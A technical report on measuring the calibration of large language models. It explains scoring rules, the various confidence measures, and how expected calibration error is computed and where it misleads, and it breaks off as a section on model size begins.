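# Calibration of large language models as they scale: expected calibration error in dense and sparse models

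## What it means for a language model's probability to be calibrated

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance of rain, on 80% of the days to which she gives 80%, and so on for every probability she uses. The same definition applies to anything that predicts probabilities, including large language models, which write text by assigning a probability to every possible next token.

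Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. A calibrated probability attached to each answer would let a reader, or a program acting on the answer, decide when to check it. It therefore matters whether calibration improves as models grow, and whether sparse models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, stay calibrated. Measuring either requires first choosing which probability to evaluate, because a model yields several for the same answer, and they often differ widely.

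### A forecaster's record

The classic definition, which Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, illustrated with a forecast of 30 percent, concerns the long run. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, carried it over to language models that answer questions. Write "confidence" for the probability a model assigns to the answer it gives. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$ between 0 and 1,

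$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

Of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% are right.

A long record can show that real forecasters are miscalibrated. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, compared almost 13 million rain forecasts, covering 734 stations across the United States over two years, with the rain that fell. In the warm season, the National Weather Service's forecasts for three days ahead averaged 15.8%, but rain fell 21.9% of the time. These averages come from nearly 250,000 forecasts, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. The gap is enough to rule out calibration, because if every figure matched its own frequency, the averages would match too. Some of the gap may come from the bookkeeping, since the Service's web page showed no figure for a 0% chance and usually none for 10%, and Bickel and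 colleagues counted every blank as zero. Matching averages would not establish calibration, because a forecaster whose low figures are too low and whose high figures are too high can still have a perfect average.

Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together, so rain on a single day doesn't refute a forecast of a 30% chance of rain. It also depends on the set of questions. A model may be calibrated on trivia questions and badly overconfident on arithmetic, so a calibration figure means little without the set of questions it was measured on.

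### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its accuracy, the share of its answers that are right, is low. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a perfectly calibrated model that assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time. A model that assigns 0.2 to every answer and is right 20% of the time is also perfectly calibrated.

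Neither model helps anyone tell its good answers from its bad ones. That ability is called discrimination. A forecaster who states the base rate every day (the overall frequency of rain, about 22% in the Weather Service's record) is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) imagine a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. A forecaster who alternates between 100% and 0% is calibrated. So is one who announces 50% every day, but her forecasts are useless for deciding whether to take an umbrella. One who alternates between 75% and 25% is miscalibrated, since it always rains after she says 75%, but she separates the wet days from the dry ones perfectly. Anyone who has seen her record can correct her forecasts by reading 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%, whereas no relabelling can make the constant 50% forecasts separate wet days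 from dry ones.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding ten points to every confidence would damage calibration but leave AUROC unchanged.

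Calibration and discrimination can also vary separately in practice. Bickel and colleagues found that as rain forecasts reached further ahead, they separated wet days from dry ones less well, while their calibration hardly changed. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 language models on a hard multiple-choice benchmark and found that a model's calibration was a poor guide to its discrimination. The correlation between the two was close to zero when models expressed confidence through hedging words.

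### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A forecaster who knows only the base rate can still be calibrated, so statisticians also use scores that reward both calibration and discrimination. Let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let $q$ be the forecast. The Brier score is the squared error $(y-q)^2$, averaged over forecasts. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is $-\log q$ if the event happens and $-\log(1-q)$ if it does not. Lower is better for both. A language model's initial training minimises log loss on each successive piece of text.

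Both scores are strictly proper. In the terms of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution from which the outcome really comes, and no other report does as well. A little algebra shows why. Suppose the event has true probability $p$. The expected Brier score of a forecast $q$ is

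$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The term $p(1-p)$ reflects the uncertainty of the event itself, which the forecaster cannot change. The term $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when $q=p$. For log loss, the expected value is $-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$, and its slope in $q$ is $(q-p)/[q(1-q)]$. The slope is negative when $q$ is below $p$ and positive when $q$ is above it, so the minimum is again at $q=p$.

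The absolute error $|y-q|$, which *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists with the other two as a possible loss, does not have this property. Its expected value, $p+q(1-2p)$, is linear in $q$, so whenever $p$ exceeds one half, reporting $q=1$ minimizes the expected error. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, the expected scores are as follows.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log loss | Absolute error |
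|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (honest) | **0.21** | **0.61** | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | **0.30** |

Log loss has no upper limit, so a forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty that no later forecasts can offset. Under the Brier score, the penalty is at most 1.

A lower Brier score or log loss does not by itself show better calibration. Foster and Hart explain that the Brier score is the sum of two parts. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often the event happened when that forecast was given. The refinement part is the variance in outcomes among days that received the same forecast. If rainy and dry days alternate, forecasting a 50% chance of rain every day gives a calibration part of 0 and a refinement part of 0.25, for a total of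 0.25. Forecasting 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry days gives 0.0625 and 0, for a total of 0.0625. The second set of forecasts has the better Brier score despite being less well calibrated. Likewise, a larger language model may have a lower log loss because it is better at telling cases apart, even if its calibration is unchanged or worse. Researchers who want to measure calibration alone therefore use expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions.

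### How a language model produces probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1, called the next-token distribution. The program running the model draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

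Temperature is a setting that divides the model's scores before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the trained model's distribution unchanged. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 at that setting, they become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at a temperature of 2, and 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at 0.5. Changing the temperature can therefore make the same model look cautious or overconfident, though the order of the tokens stays the same.

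A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A post-trained model is a base model trained further to follow instructions, please human raters or reason through problems. This further training changes the model's probabilities as well as how it responds. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) observe in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever behaviour earns the most reward. The question "Is Qwen3 calibrated?" is therefore ambiguous, because Alibaba's Qwen3 models exist in both base and post-trained versions.

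A dense model uses all its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, for every token. In this report, a sparse model is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. Its size can therefore be measured in total parameters or in active parameters, the ones used for a given token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion total parameters and about 3 billion active ones, whereas the dense Qwen3-32B uses all of its 32 billion. Both kinds of model output a probability distribution over the next token, so every definition of confidence applies to both.

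### Six confidences for one question

Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of France?" and, in this invented example, gives the next token a probability of 0.40 of being "Paris", 0.45 of being "The" and 0.10 of being "It". After "The", the model almost always continues with "capital of France is Paris", and after "It", it almost always writes "'s Paris". Together, these three openings give a probability of nearly 0.95 that the model answers Paris, so its confidence in that answer is much higher than the 0.40 it assigns to "Paris" as the next token.

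The *next-token probability* of "Paris" is 0.40. This is a forecast about text, and it is calibrated if 40% of texts that reach this point continue directly with "Paris". It is far too low as a measure of whether the model has the right answer, because the model has divided its probability among several ways of saying the same thing. Jiang and colleagues give a single-word example in which replacing the correct answer "devoted" with its near-synonym "dedicated" raised the probability from 0.04 to 0.94.

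Asking for a *multiple-choice letter* removes the problem of wording. The prompt lists the options, say (A) Rome, (B) Paris and (C) Berlin, and the experimenter reads off the probability of each letter. Kadavath and colleagues used this format because each option corresponds to one token and the model sees all the options before choosing. But the letter's probability measures the weight of one option against the others listed. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration became markedly worse. High confidence in (B) over (A) and (C) may not carry over to an open question, where the model has to supply the answer itself.

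For a response of several tokens, researchers often use a *length-normalised probability*. If $x$ is the question and $y$ is a response made up of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, it is

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\right)^{1/n},$$

the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Without the exponent $1/n$, every long response would look improbable simply for being long. Suppose each word is one token, the model gives "The" 0.45 and the final "Paris" 0.98, and the four words between them are certain. The six-word sentence then has a probability of 0.44 and a length-normalised probability of 0.87. The bare answer "Paris" still has 0.40. The trouble with the measure is that a geometric mean is not the probability of any event. Padding a response with predictable words raises it, whether or not the answer is right.

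The share of samples that mean "Paris" comes closer to what most people would call the model's confidence in its answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) draw many responses at a temperature of 1, have a second language model reduce each to a short answer, and group the responses by that answer. The largest group's share of the samples is the confidence. In the invented case it is about 0.94, since "Paris", "It's Paris" and the full sentence all count together. Calibration of this share is called semantic calibration. Measuring it takes more computation because each question needs many responses, and a small number of samples gives only a coarse estimate.

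Kadavath and colleagues also introduced *P(True)*, the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. The experimenter shows the model the question and its proposed answer, asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and reads the probability of (A). *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) still uses this method, but with the model's full response in place of a short answer. In the original experiments, P(True) tended to be near 50% and was poorly calibrated unless the prompt included worked examples. One possible difficulty, according to Kadavath and colleagues, is that the model isn't explicitly told whether the answer is its own. They distinguished P(True) from P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, which they trained a model to estimate from the question alone.

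The last kind is *verbalised confidence*, which the model states in its response, either as a figure ("95%") or as a hedge ("probably Paris"). A figure is easy to score if the model produces one in a readable form. A hedge must first be converted into a number, and Tao and colleagues used another language model to do this. People disagree about the right number. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), some readers took "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%. A score for hedging therefore depends on the conversion as well as on the model's calibration.

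### When the confidences disagree

In the Paris example, 0.40, 0.87 and 0.94 all come from one distribution. They differ because they describe different things, not because of a fault in the model. Measured confidences also differ in ways that arithmetic alone does not explain. The most visible difference is between the confidence a model states and the confidence implied by its token probabilities.

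*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of five models, reports that stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above token-probability confidence on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. One of the five, Google's small Gemma-3-4B, was right 15.7% of the time, and its expected calibration error was 0.50 by its token probabilities and 0.78 by its stated confidence. Both errors are very large, but accuracy that low leaves unusual room for overconfidence, so the size of the gap may not carry over to stronger models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

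The token probability of an answer depends on the text before it, so it is not a fixed quantity against which to judge other measures of confidence. Kim and Kang (2026) show this in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, which tests five open post-trained models on four sets of questions, making 20 combinations. For each question, they held fixed the model's answer, its stated confidence and the judgement of whether the answer was right, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its length-normalised probability. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a best guess and a probability. The same answers looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations under the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 under the longer prompt. In 8 of the 20, changing the text also changed whether stated or token confidence had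 the lower calibration error.

Most of that shift came from the instruction. A prompt that asked only for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, removed much of the difference. One possible reason, which Kim and Kang's experiment does not isolate, is that a chat model given a bare question is likely to begin with a full sentence. In the Paris example, the word "Paris" alone then gets little probability however sure the model is. An instruction to answer briefly rules out the full sentence. But the ranking of the answers changed too, with the average AUROC of the token score rising from 0.568 to 0.757, so a simple rescaling of the numbers cannot undo the effect. The shift also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters and was weaker in base models.

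A model's stated confidence may not be an estimate of correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. Token probabilities behaved more like a measure of the evidence for the answer. The pattern for stated confidence held in four models without extended reasoning and in four reasoning models. If that is correct, a poor calibration score for stated confidence reflects the model's commitment to its answer as well as its misjudgment of its own knowledge.

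No single kind of confidence is best by every measure. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares three kinds on the same answers by OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini to 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement among samples had the strongest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). Yet stated confidence was the best guide to which answers to withhold. With only 50 questions, the order is uncertain and could easily change in a larger test. On 50 competition mathematics problems, the model gave a readable stated confidence only three times, too few to assess its calibration.

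Whether a model is calibrated therefore depends on which probability, prompt and questions are used. When the probability is the share of sampled responses that give an answer, it also depends on which responses count as the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that a model can be calibrated under one grouping and miscalibrated under another. Developers rarely publish any of this information. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Almost all public knowledge about scale and calibration comes from outside researchers, who have chosen different probabilities to measure.

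## How expected calibration error is computed and where it misleads

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If $c$ is the confidence of an answer, and $y$ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the exact definition is

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|P(y=1\mid c)-c\bigr|.$$

The term $P(y=1\mid c)$ is the model's accuracy on answers with confidence exactly $c$. A finite test rarely has enough of these answers to estimate it. Among a thousand answers, there may be only one with a confidence of 0.7312, and whether it is right or wrong is little evidence of how accurate the model is at that confidence. Researchers therefore group answers with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy.

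### The calculation

Start with a set of answers, each with a confidence and a mark of right or wrong. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into $B$ bins, and put each answer in the bin that contains its confidence. For each bin $b$, compute the accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and the average confidence $\mathrm{conf}_b$. Then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

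where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total.

The usual citation for this formula is *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015), though the same researchers had already defined the measure in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014). They used ten bins. They studied binary classifiers, so they compared the predicted probability of one outcome with how often it occurred. Studies of language models usually compare the model's confidence in its chosen answer with how often that answer is right. In one of the 2015 experiments, on simulated data, a classifier was right 99% of the time and had an AUROC of 1.00, yet its ECE was 0.14. Recalibrating its probabilities lowered the ECE to 0.00 without changing the accuracy or AUROC.

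Suppose a language model answers 100 questions and uses only three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Share of answers | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 44 | 0.88 | +0.07 | 0.50 | 0.035 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | +0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| **Total** | **100** | **77** | | | | **0.060** |

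The ECE is 0.06, or 6 percentage points. A reliability diagram plots the same data, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. If a model is perfectly calibrated, its points lie on the diagonal. Here the model is overconfident at 0.95 and 0.75, where the points fall below the diagonal, and underconfident at 0.55, where the point lies above it. ECE is the average vertical distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers at each point.

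Merging the three bins into one gives an average confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.77, so the ECE falls to 0.04, although the model and its answers are the same. The ECE falls because the underconfidence in the bin at 0.55 cancels part of the overconfidence in the other two. Merging only the two upper bins would leave the ECE at 0.06, because the model is overconfident in both.

Merging bins can never raise the ECE of a given set of answers, so the lowest ECE that any binning can give is the one-bin value, the absolute difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a benchmark of the confidence of recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reports this difference with its sign, as a "calibration gap". In the example it is +0.04. The sign shows whether a model is 4 points too confident or 4 points too cautious, which ECE does not.

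### Choices that change the number

A single bin hides errors, but too many bins also make ECE misleading. If every answer has a slightly different confidence and gets its own bin, each bin's accuracy is 0 or 1, and ECE becomes the average absolute error, which is not a proper score. A perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are all very close to 0.7 would then have an ECE of about 0.42. A useful number of bins lies between these extremes and depends on how much data there is.

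*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured the ECE of 117,702 image-recognition networks using between 5 and 500 bins. ECE rose with the number of bins, and it rose fastest after temperature scaling, a correction that sets a model's temperature using separate data. For the corrected networks, ECE had doubled at 100 bins and quintupled at 500, and the network rankings at 100 and 500 bins were almost uncorrelated.

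Expected calibration error also depends on where the bin edges fall. Equal-width bins divide the confidence range evenly, for example into tenths. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of answers, so their edges depend on the model's confidences. The 100 answers in the example give the following results.

| Treatment of the same 100 answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Ten equal-width bins, average gap | 0.060 |
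| Four equal-width bins, with 0.75 in the lower of two adjoining bins | 0.040 |
| Four equal-width bins, with 0.75 in the upper of the two | 0.060 |
| Two equal-mass bins, average gap | 0.040 |
| Ten equal-width bins, root-mean-square gap | 0.061 |
| Ten equal-width bins, maximum gap | 0.070 |

The second and third rows differ only in whether a confidence that falls exactly on an edge goes into the bin below or the bin above. This hardly matters for token probabilities, which rarely fall on an edge, but it matters for stated confidences, because models tend to repeat a few round figures such as 90%. With ten equal-width bins, the edge rule determines whether answers at 90% share a bin with those at 85% or those at 95%. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) puts an edge value in the lower bin, but many studies don't give their rule.

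Evaluators also choose how much of the model's distribution to evaluate. Standard ECE uses only the top answer, so if a model gives four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04, only the 0.60 enters the calculation. This lost nothing when the measure was applied to two outcomes, since the probability of rain determines the probability of no rain, but it can leave out useful information when there are more. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry et al., 2019) gives the example of a physician who cares about the second or third most likely disease.

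The way calibration error is calculated can also change how well a method appears to work. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning on an image classifier. This method replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, measured on separate data. It reduced standard ECE by 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015. When they calculated the error separately for each class of image and then averaged, it fell by only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181. Histogram binning corrects almost exactly the quantity that standard ECE measures, which accounts for some of its apparent success.

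The last choice is how to combine the gaps. The root-mean-square version squares them before averaging, then takes the square root of the average, which gives large gaps more weight. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer it because very badly calibrated predictions tend to do the most harm. Maximum calibration error, which Naeini and colleagues introduced alongside ECE, is the largest gap in any bin, and is relevant where a single unreliable range of confidence would be dangerous. However, a bin with three answers counts as much as a bin with three thousand, so the maximum often comes from the bin with the least data.

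### The error that a perfectly calibrated model shows

Even with sensible bins, ECE is almost never zero for a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.7, and each really does have a 70% chance of being right. The number of right answers will usually not be exactly 70. The standard deviation of the observed accuracy is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/100}$, or about 4.6 percentage points, and the expected absolute gap is

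$$\mathbb{E}\,|\mathrm{acc}-0.7|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{100}}\approx 0.037.$$

The model appears to be miscalibrated by about 3.7 points. Its accuracy will be too high in some tests and too low in others, but these errors do not average out because ECE takes their absolute values. Adding more bins does not help, because each contributes its own positive gap. The gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers in a bin, so it would be about 1.8 points with 400 answers and about 0.4 with 10,000.

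By the same arithmetic, a perfectly calibrated model with the 100 confidences in the worked example would have an ECE of about 0.05 on average, so the measured 0.06 is hardly evidence of miscalibration. With 1,000 answers in the same proportions, a perfectly calibrated model would average about 0.015, and a measured 0.06 would be hard to attribute to chance.

Roelofs and colleagues studied this bias by simulation, because the true calibration error is unknown on real data. Using the outputs of ten image classifiers, they fitted one smooth curve to the distribution of confidences and another to accuracy as a function of confidence, then calculated the true error from the two curves. They drew many samples from the fitted curves, measured ECE on each, and compared the average with the true error. The standard method, with 15 equal-width bins, was biased, and the bias was worst for perfectly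 calibrated models. Equal-mass bins had less bias than equal-width bins on all three image datasets.

Another of their simulations measured how many answers are needed to distinguish a miscalibrated model from a calibrated one. Confidences were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test had a 5% false-alarm rate. Detecting a true error of 2 points took more than 10,000 samples. With fewer than 500, only an error above 10 points was reliably detectable. These figures are for the root-mean-square gap and one particular shape of miscalibration, so they don't apply exactly to a language model's ordinary ECE. But they suggest that a test of a few hundred questions, which is common for language models, is too small to establish differences of two or three points.

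Measured ECE can also be too low, because overconfident and underconfident answers can cancel inside a bin, as they did in the worked example. No amount of data corrects this while the bins stay wide. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins with the least bias grew with the sample size.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) shows that changing the number of bins can reverse which models have the higher ECE. The researchers tested a family of image classifiers of various sizes on about 40,000 images, after temperature scaling. The more accurate models had the higher ECE with 100 bins, but the lower ECE with 5,000 bins, which left about eight images in each. Chance produces smaller gaps between confidence and accuracy when accuracy is near 100% than when it is near 50%, so using many bins inflated the ECE of the less accurate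 models most.

### Alternatives and the faults they repair

Most alternatives to ECE address one weakness. Adaptive calibration error, which Nixon and colleagues introduced, addresses unevenly filled bins. Neural networks tend to be very confident, so most predictions fall into the top one or two equal-width bins and the others are nearly empty. The adaptive version uses bins that each hold the same number of predictions. In one of their experiments, it ranked recalibration methods much more consistently as the number of bins changed from 10 to 50.

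As they defined it, though, adaptive calibration error also treats each class separately and averages the results, which can mislead when there are many classes. On a set of small images from 120 classes, Tao, Zhu and colleagues found that a class-by-class error with equal-mass bins ranked networks in nearly the reverse order of some widely used measures. They suspect this happens because most probabilities for any one class are tiny, so the few large ones share a single very wide bin. Using equal-mass bins for the top answer alone avoids this problem.

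Two other methods address the bias from small samples. The debiased estimator estimates how much of each bin's gap is due to chance and subtracts it. The sweep estimator, which Roelofs and colleagues proposed, chooses the number of bins from the data. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. It treats a fall in accuracy at higher confidence as a sign that the bins have become too small and noisy. Across their realistic simulations, the sweep estimator's average bias was about a third lower than the debiased estimator's, but the debiased estimator did better when the model was perfectly calibrated. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the sweep estimator for all its calibration results. The sweep estimator assumes that more confident answers are more often right,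 which is reasonable for a classifier trained on log loss but less certain for a chat model's stated confidence.

SmoothECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran proposed in 2023, removes the bins and prevents ECE from jumping when a model's predictions barely change. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the jump with two equally common cases, one in which the event always happens and one in which it never does. A model that gives both a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. If its predictions change to 0.501 for the first case and 0.499 for the second, each prediction applies to only one case, so the true frequencies are 100% and 0%, and the exact ECE is 0.499. Binned ECE stays at 0 if both predictions share a bin but rises to 0.499 if a bin edge falls between them.

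To avoid this, SmoothECE averages over neighbouring confidences. At each point $t$ between 0 and 1, it adds up the differences between outcome and confidence for all the answers, giving the most weight to answers whose confidence is near $t$:

$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma=\int_0^1\Bigl|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_\sigma(t,c_i)\,(y_i-c_i)\Bigr|\,dt.$$

The weight $K_\sigma$ is a bell curve of width $\sigma$, reflected at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside that range. In Chidambaram and colleagues' example, the two small groups at 0.499 and 0.501 are so close together that their errors nearly cancel, and the result stays near zero. The width matters because a very wide curve acts like one large bin. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the method sets the width automatically, at the value where $\sigma$ equals the resulting SmoothECE.

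It is unclear how much the jumps matter in practice. Chidambaram and colleagues compared binned ECE with a smoothed measure they devised and found nearly identical results on standard image classifiers. They also proved that, when there are finitely many possible inputs, jumps occur only if a model gives exactly the same probability to at least two of them. Image classifiers rarely do this, but a chat model that says "95%" for half of all questions does it constantly, so the agreement found on image classifiers may not extend to stated confidence.

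For next-token predictions, the main fault of standard ECE is that it ignores every token except the most likely one. Sampling can pick any token, so the other probabilities matter too. Calculating the error separately for each token would include them, but most tokens are too rare for a reliable estimate. *Full-ECE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that in a test set of 5,000 sentences, 30% of the vocabulary never appeared and another 41% appeared ten times or fewer.

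Their solution, Full-ECE, puts the probabilities of all tokens into one shared set of bins. If the model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, each goes into the bin for its value, and the token that actually follows counts as a success. A rare word with a probability of 0.20 shares its bin with every other token given about the same probability. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of bins from 5 to 500 for a model with 2 billion parameters, the relative standard deviation of Full-ECE was 7.6%, against 40.9% for the token-by-token version. The figures for a 7-billion-parameter model were similar. Full-ECE also fell steadily as another model trained, which they count in its favour, though in doing so they assume that training improves calibration. Because Full-ECE checks probabilities against the next token in a text, it measures how well calibrated a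 model's predictions of text are, not whether its answers are true.

### Why a low ECE can mislead

Even with these refinements, ECE doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well the confidences separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that predicting the overall accuracy every time pushes ECE towards zero. If all 100 answers in the worked example had a confidence of 0.77, ECE would fall from 0.06 to 0 and SmoothECE would also be 0, but the Brier score would worsen from 0.168 to 0.177. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) criticises SmoothECE diagrams for leaving out sharpness (how informative the confidences are) and found that this made two recalibration methods hard to compare.

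When a language model gives nearly the same confidence to every answer, ECE mostly reflects the model's overall accuracy, and it looks good if that confidence is close to the accuracy. A model that is always 97% confident has an ECE of 0.02 on an easy test where it is right 95% of the time and 0.57 on a hard one where it is right 40% of the time. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 models, and found that many models gave almost uniform confidence. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* also warns about uniformly high confidence on easy tests. Müller and colleagues therefore print a calibration plot, with the number of answers in each bin, beside every ECE they discuss, so readers can see whether nearly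 all the answers have similar confidence.

The opposite mistake is to reject a good method because its ECE is high. *JUCAL* (2026), which tests ways of combining several classifiers' predictions on text and images, found that a method called calibrate-then-pool was second best overall across its metrics but among the worst on ECE. That high ECE matters to someone who needs the predicted probabilities to match how often the answers are correct, but not to someone who only wants to rank answers from most to least reliable, and who could in any case recalibrate the probabilities afterwards.

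An average can also hide how well a model is calibrated in the range of confidence that matters for a decision. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence, and concluded that none was well calibrated overall. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a gap of 0.22 in its worst bin, but its gap at the highest level of confidence was 0.05, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a gap of 0.008 at that level. Most of the other models did poorly there, expressing high confidence in answers that were often wrong. For a user who accepts only answers given with the highest confidence, the gap at that level matters far more than the average or the maximum.

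### Comparing models of different sizes

Published ECE values are rarely comparable across studies. *ConfidenceBench* uses ten equal-width bins and adds smoothed diagrams because ECE depends on the choice of bins. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) also pairs ten bins with SmoothECE, while *JUCAL* uses 15 bins. Comparing a small model's ECE from one paper with a large model's from another therefore reveals little about the effect of size. Measuring that effect requires a single test that evaluates all the models in the same way.

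Every model must be scored on the same questions, even after filtering. Small models more often fail to give a readable answer or confidence. If those cases are mostly hard questions and an experimenter drops them, the small model gets an easier test than the large one. The prompt must also be the same, since Kim and Kang found that a change of wording could turn apparent underconfidence into overconfidence. But a prompt that suits a large chat model may confuse a small base model, so Müller and colleagues tried four prompts and, for their main results, used the one that the different types of model understood best.

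It is hard to keep bins the same across models. Equal-width bins have fixed edges, but if a larger model is more confident, its answers will be concentrated in the top bin. Equal-mass bins hold the same number of answers for every model, but their edges differ between models. Either choice can affect the comparison, so it is safer to try both, with several numbers of bins, and to trust a trend with model size only if it appears every time. This check would have revealed the reversal that Minderer and colleagues found.

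The number of questions must also match, because a smaller sample raises ECE even when calibration is the same. If a perfectly calibrated model has all its confidences near 0.7 and its answers are sorted into ten equal-mass bins, its expected ECE is about 8 points with 200 questions and about 1 point with 10,000. Drawing several responses to each question does not fully make up for having few questions, because responses to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Müller and colleagues drew ten responses to each of 250 questions from every dataset, which gives less information than single responses to 2,500 different questions.

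Resampling the questions many times and recalculating ECE, as Müller and colleagues did, shows how much ECE varies by chance but does not remove its upward bias, which is present in every resample. A simulation can estimate that bias by keeping each model's confidences, marking each answer right at random with a probability equal to its confidence, and computing ECE. The average over many runs is the ECE expected from a perfectly calibrated model with those confidences. Suppose a small model has a measured ECE of 0.06 and a simulated one of 0.05, while a large model has 0.03 and 0.02. The large model's measured ECE is half the small one's, but these results do not establish that either model is miscalibrated or that the large one is better calibrated.

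## Model size and calibration on next tokens and multiple-choice questions

In early experiments on size and calibration, which used image classifiers, larger networks were more overconfident. Larger base language models, however, have usually been better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. On next tokens, even small base models have so little calibration error that the effect of size is hard to measure.

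### Image classifiers

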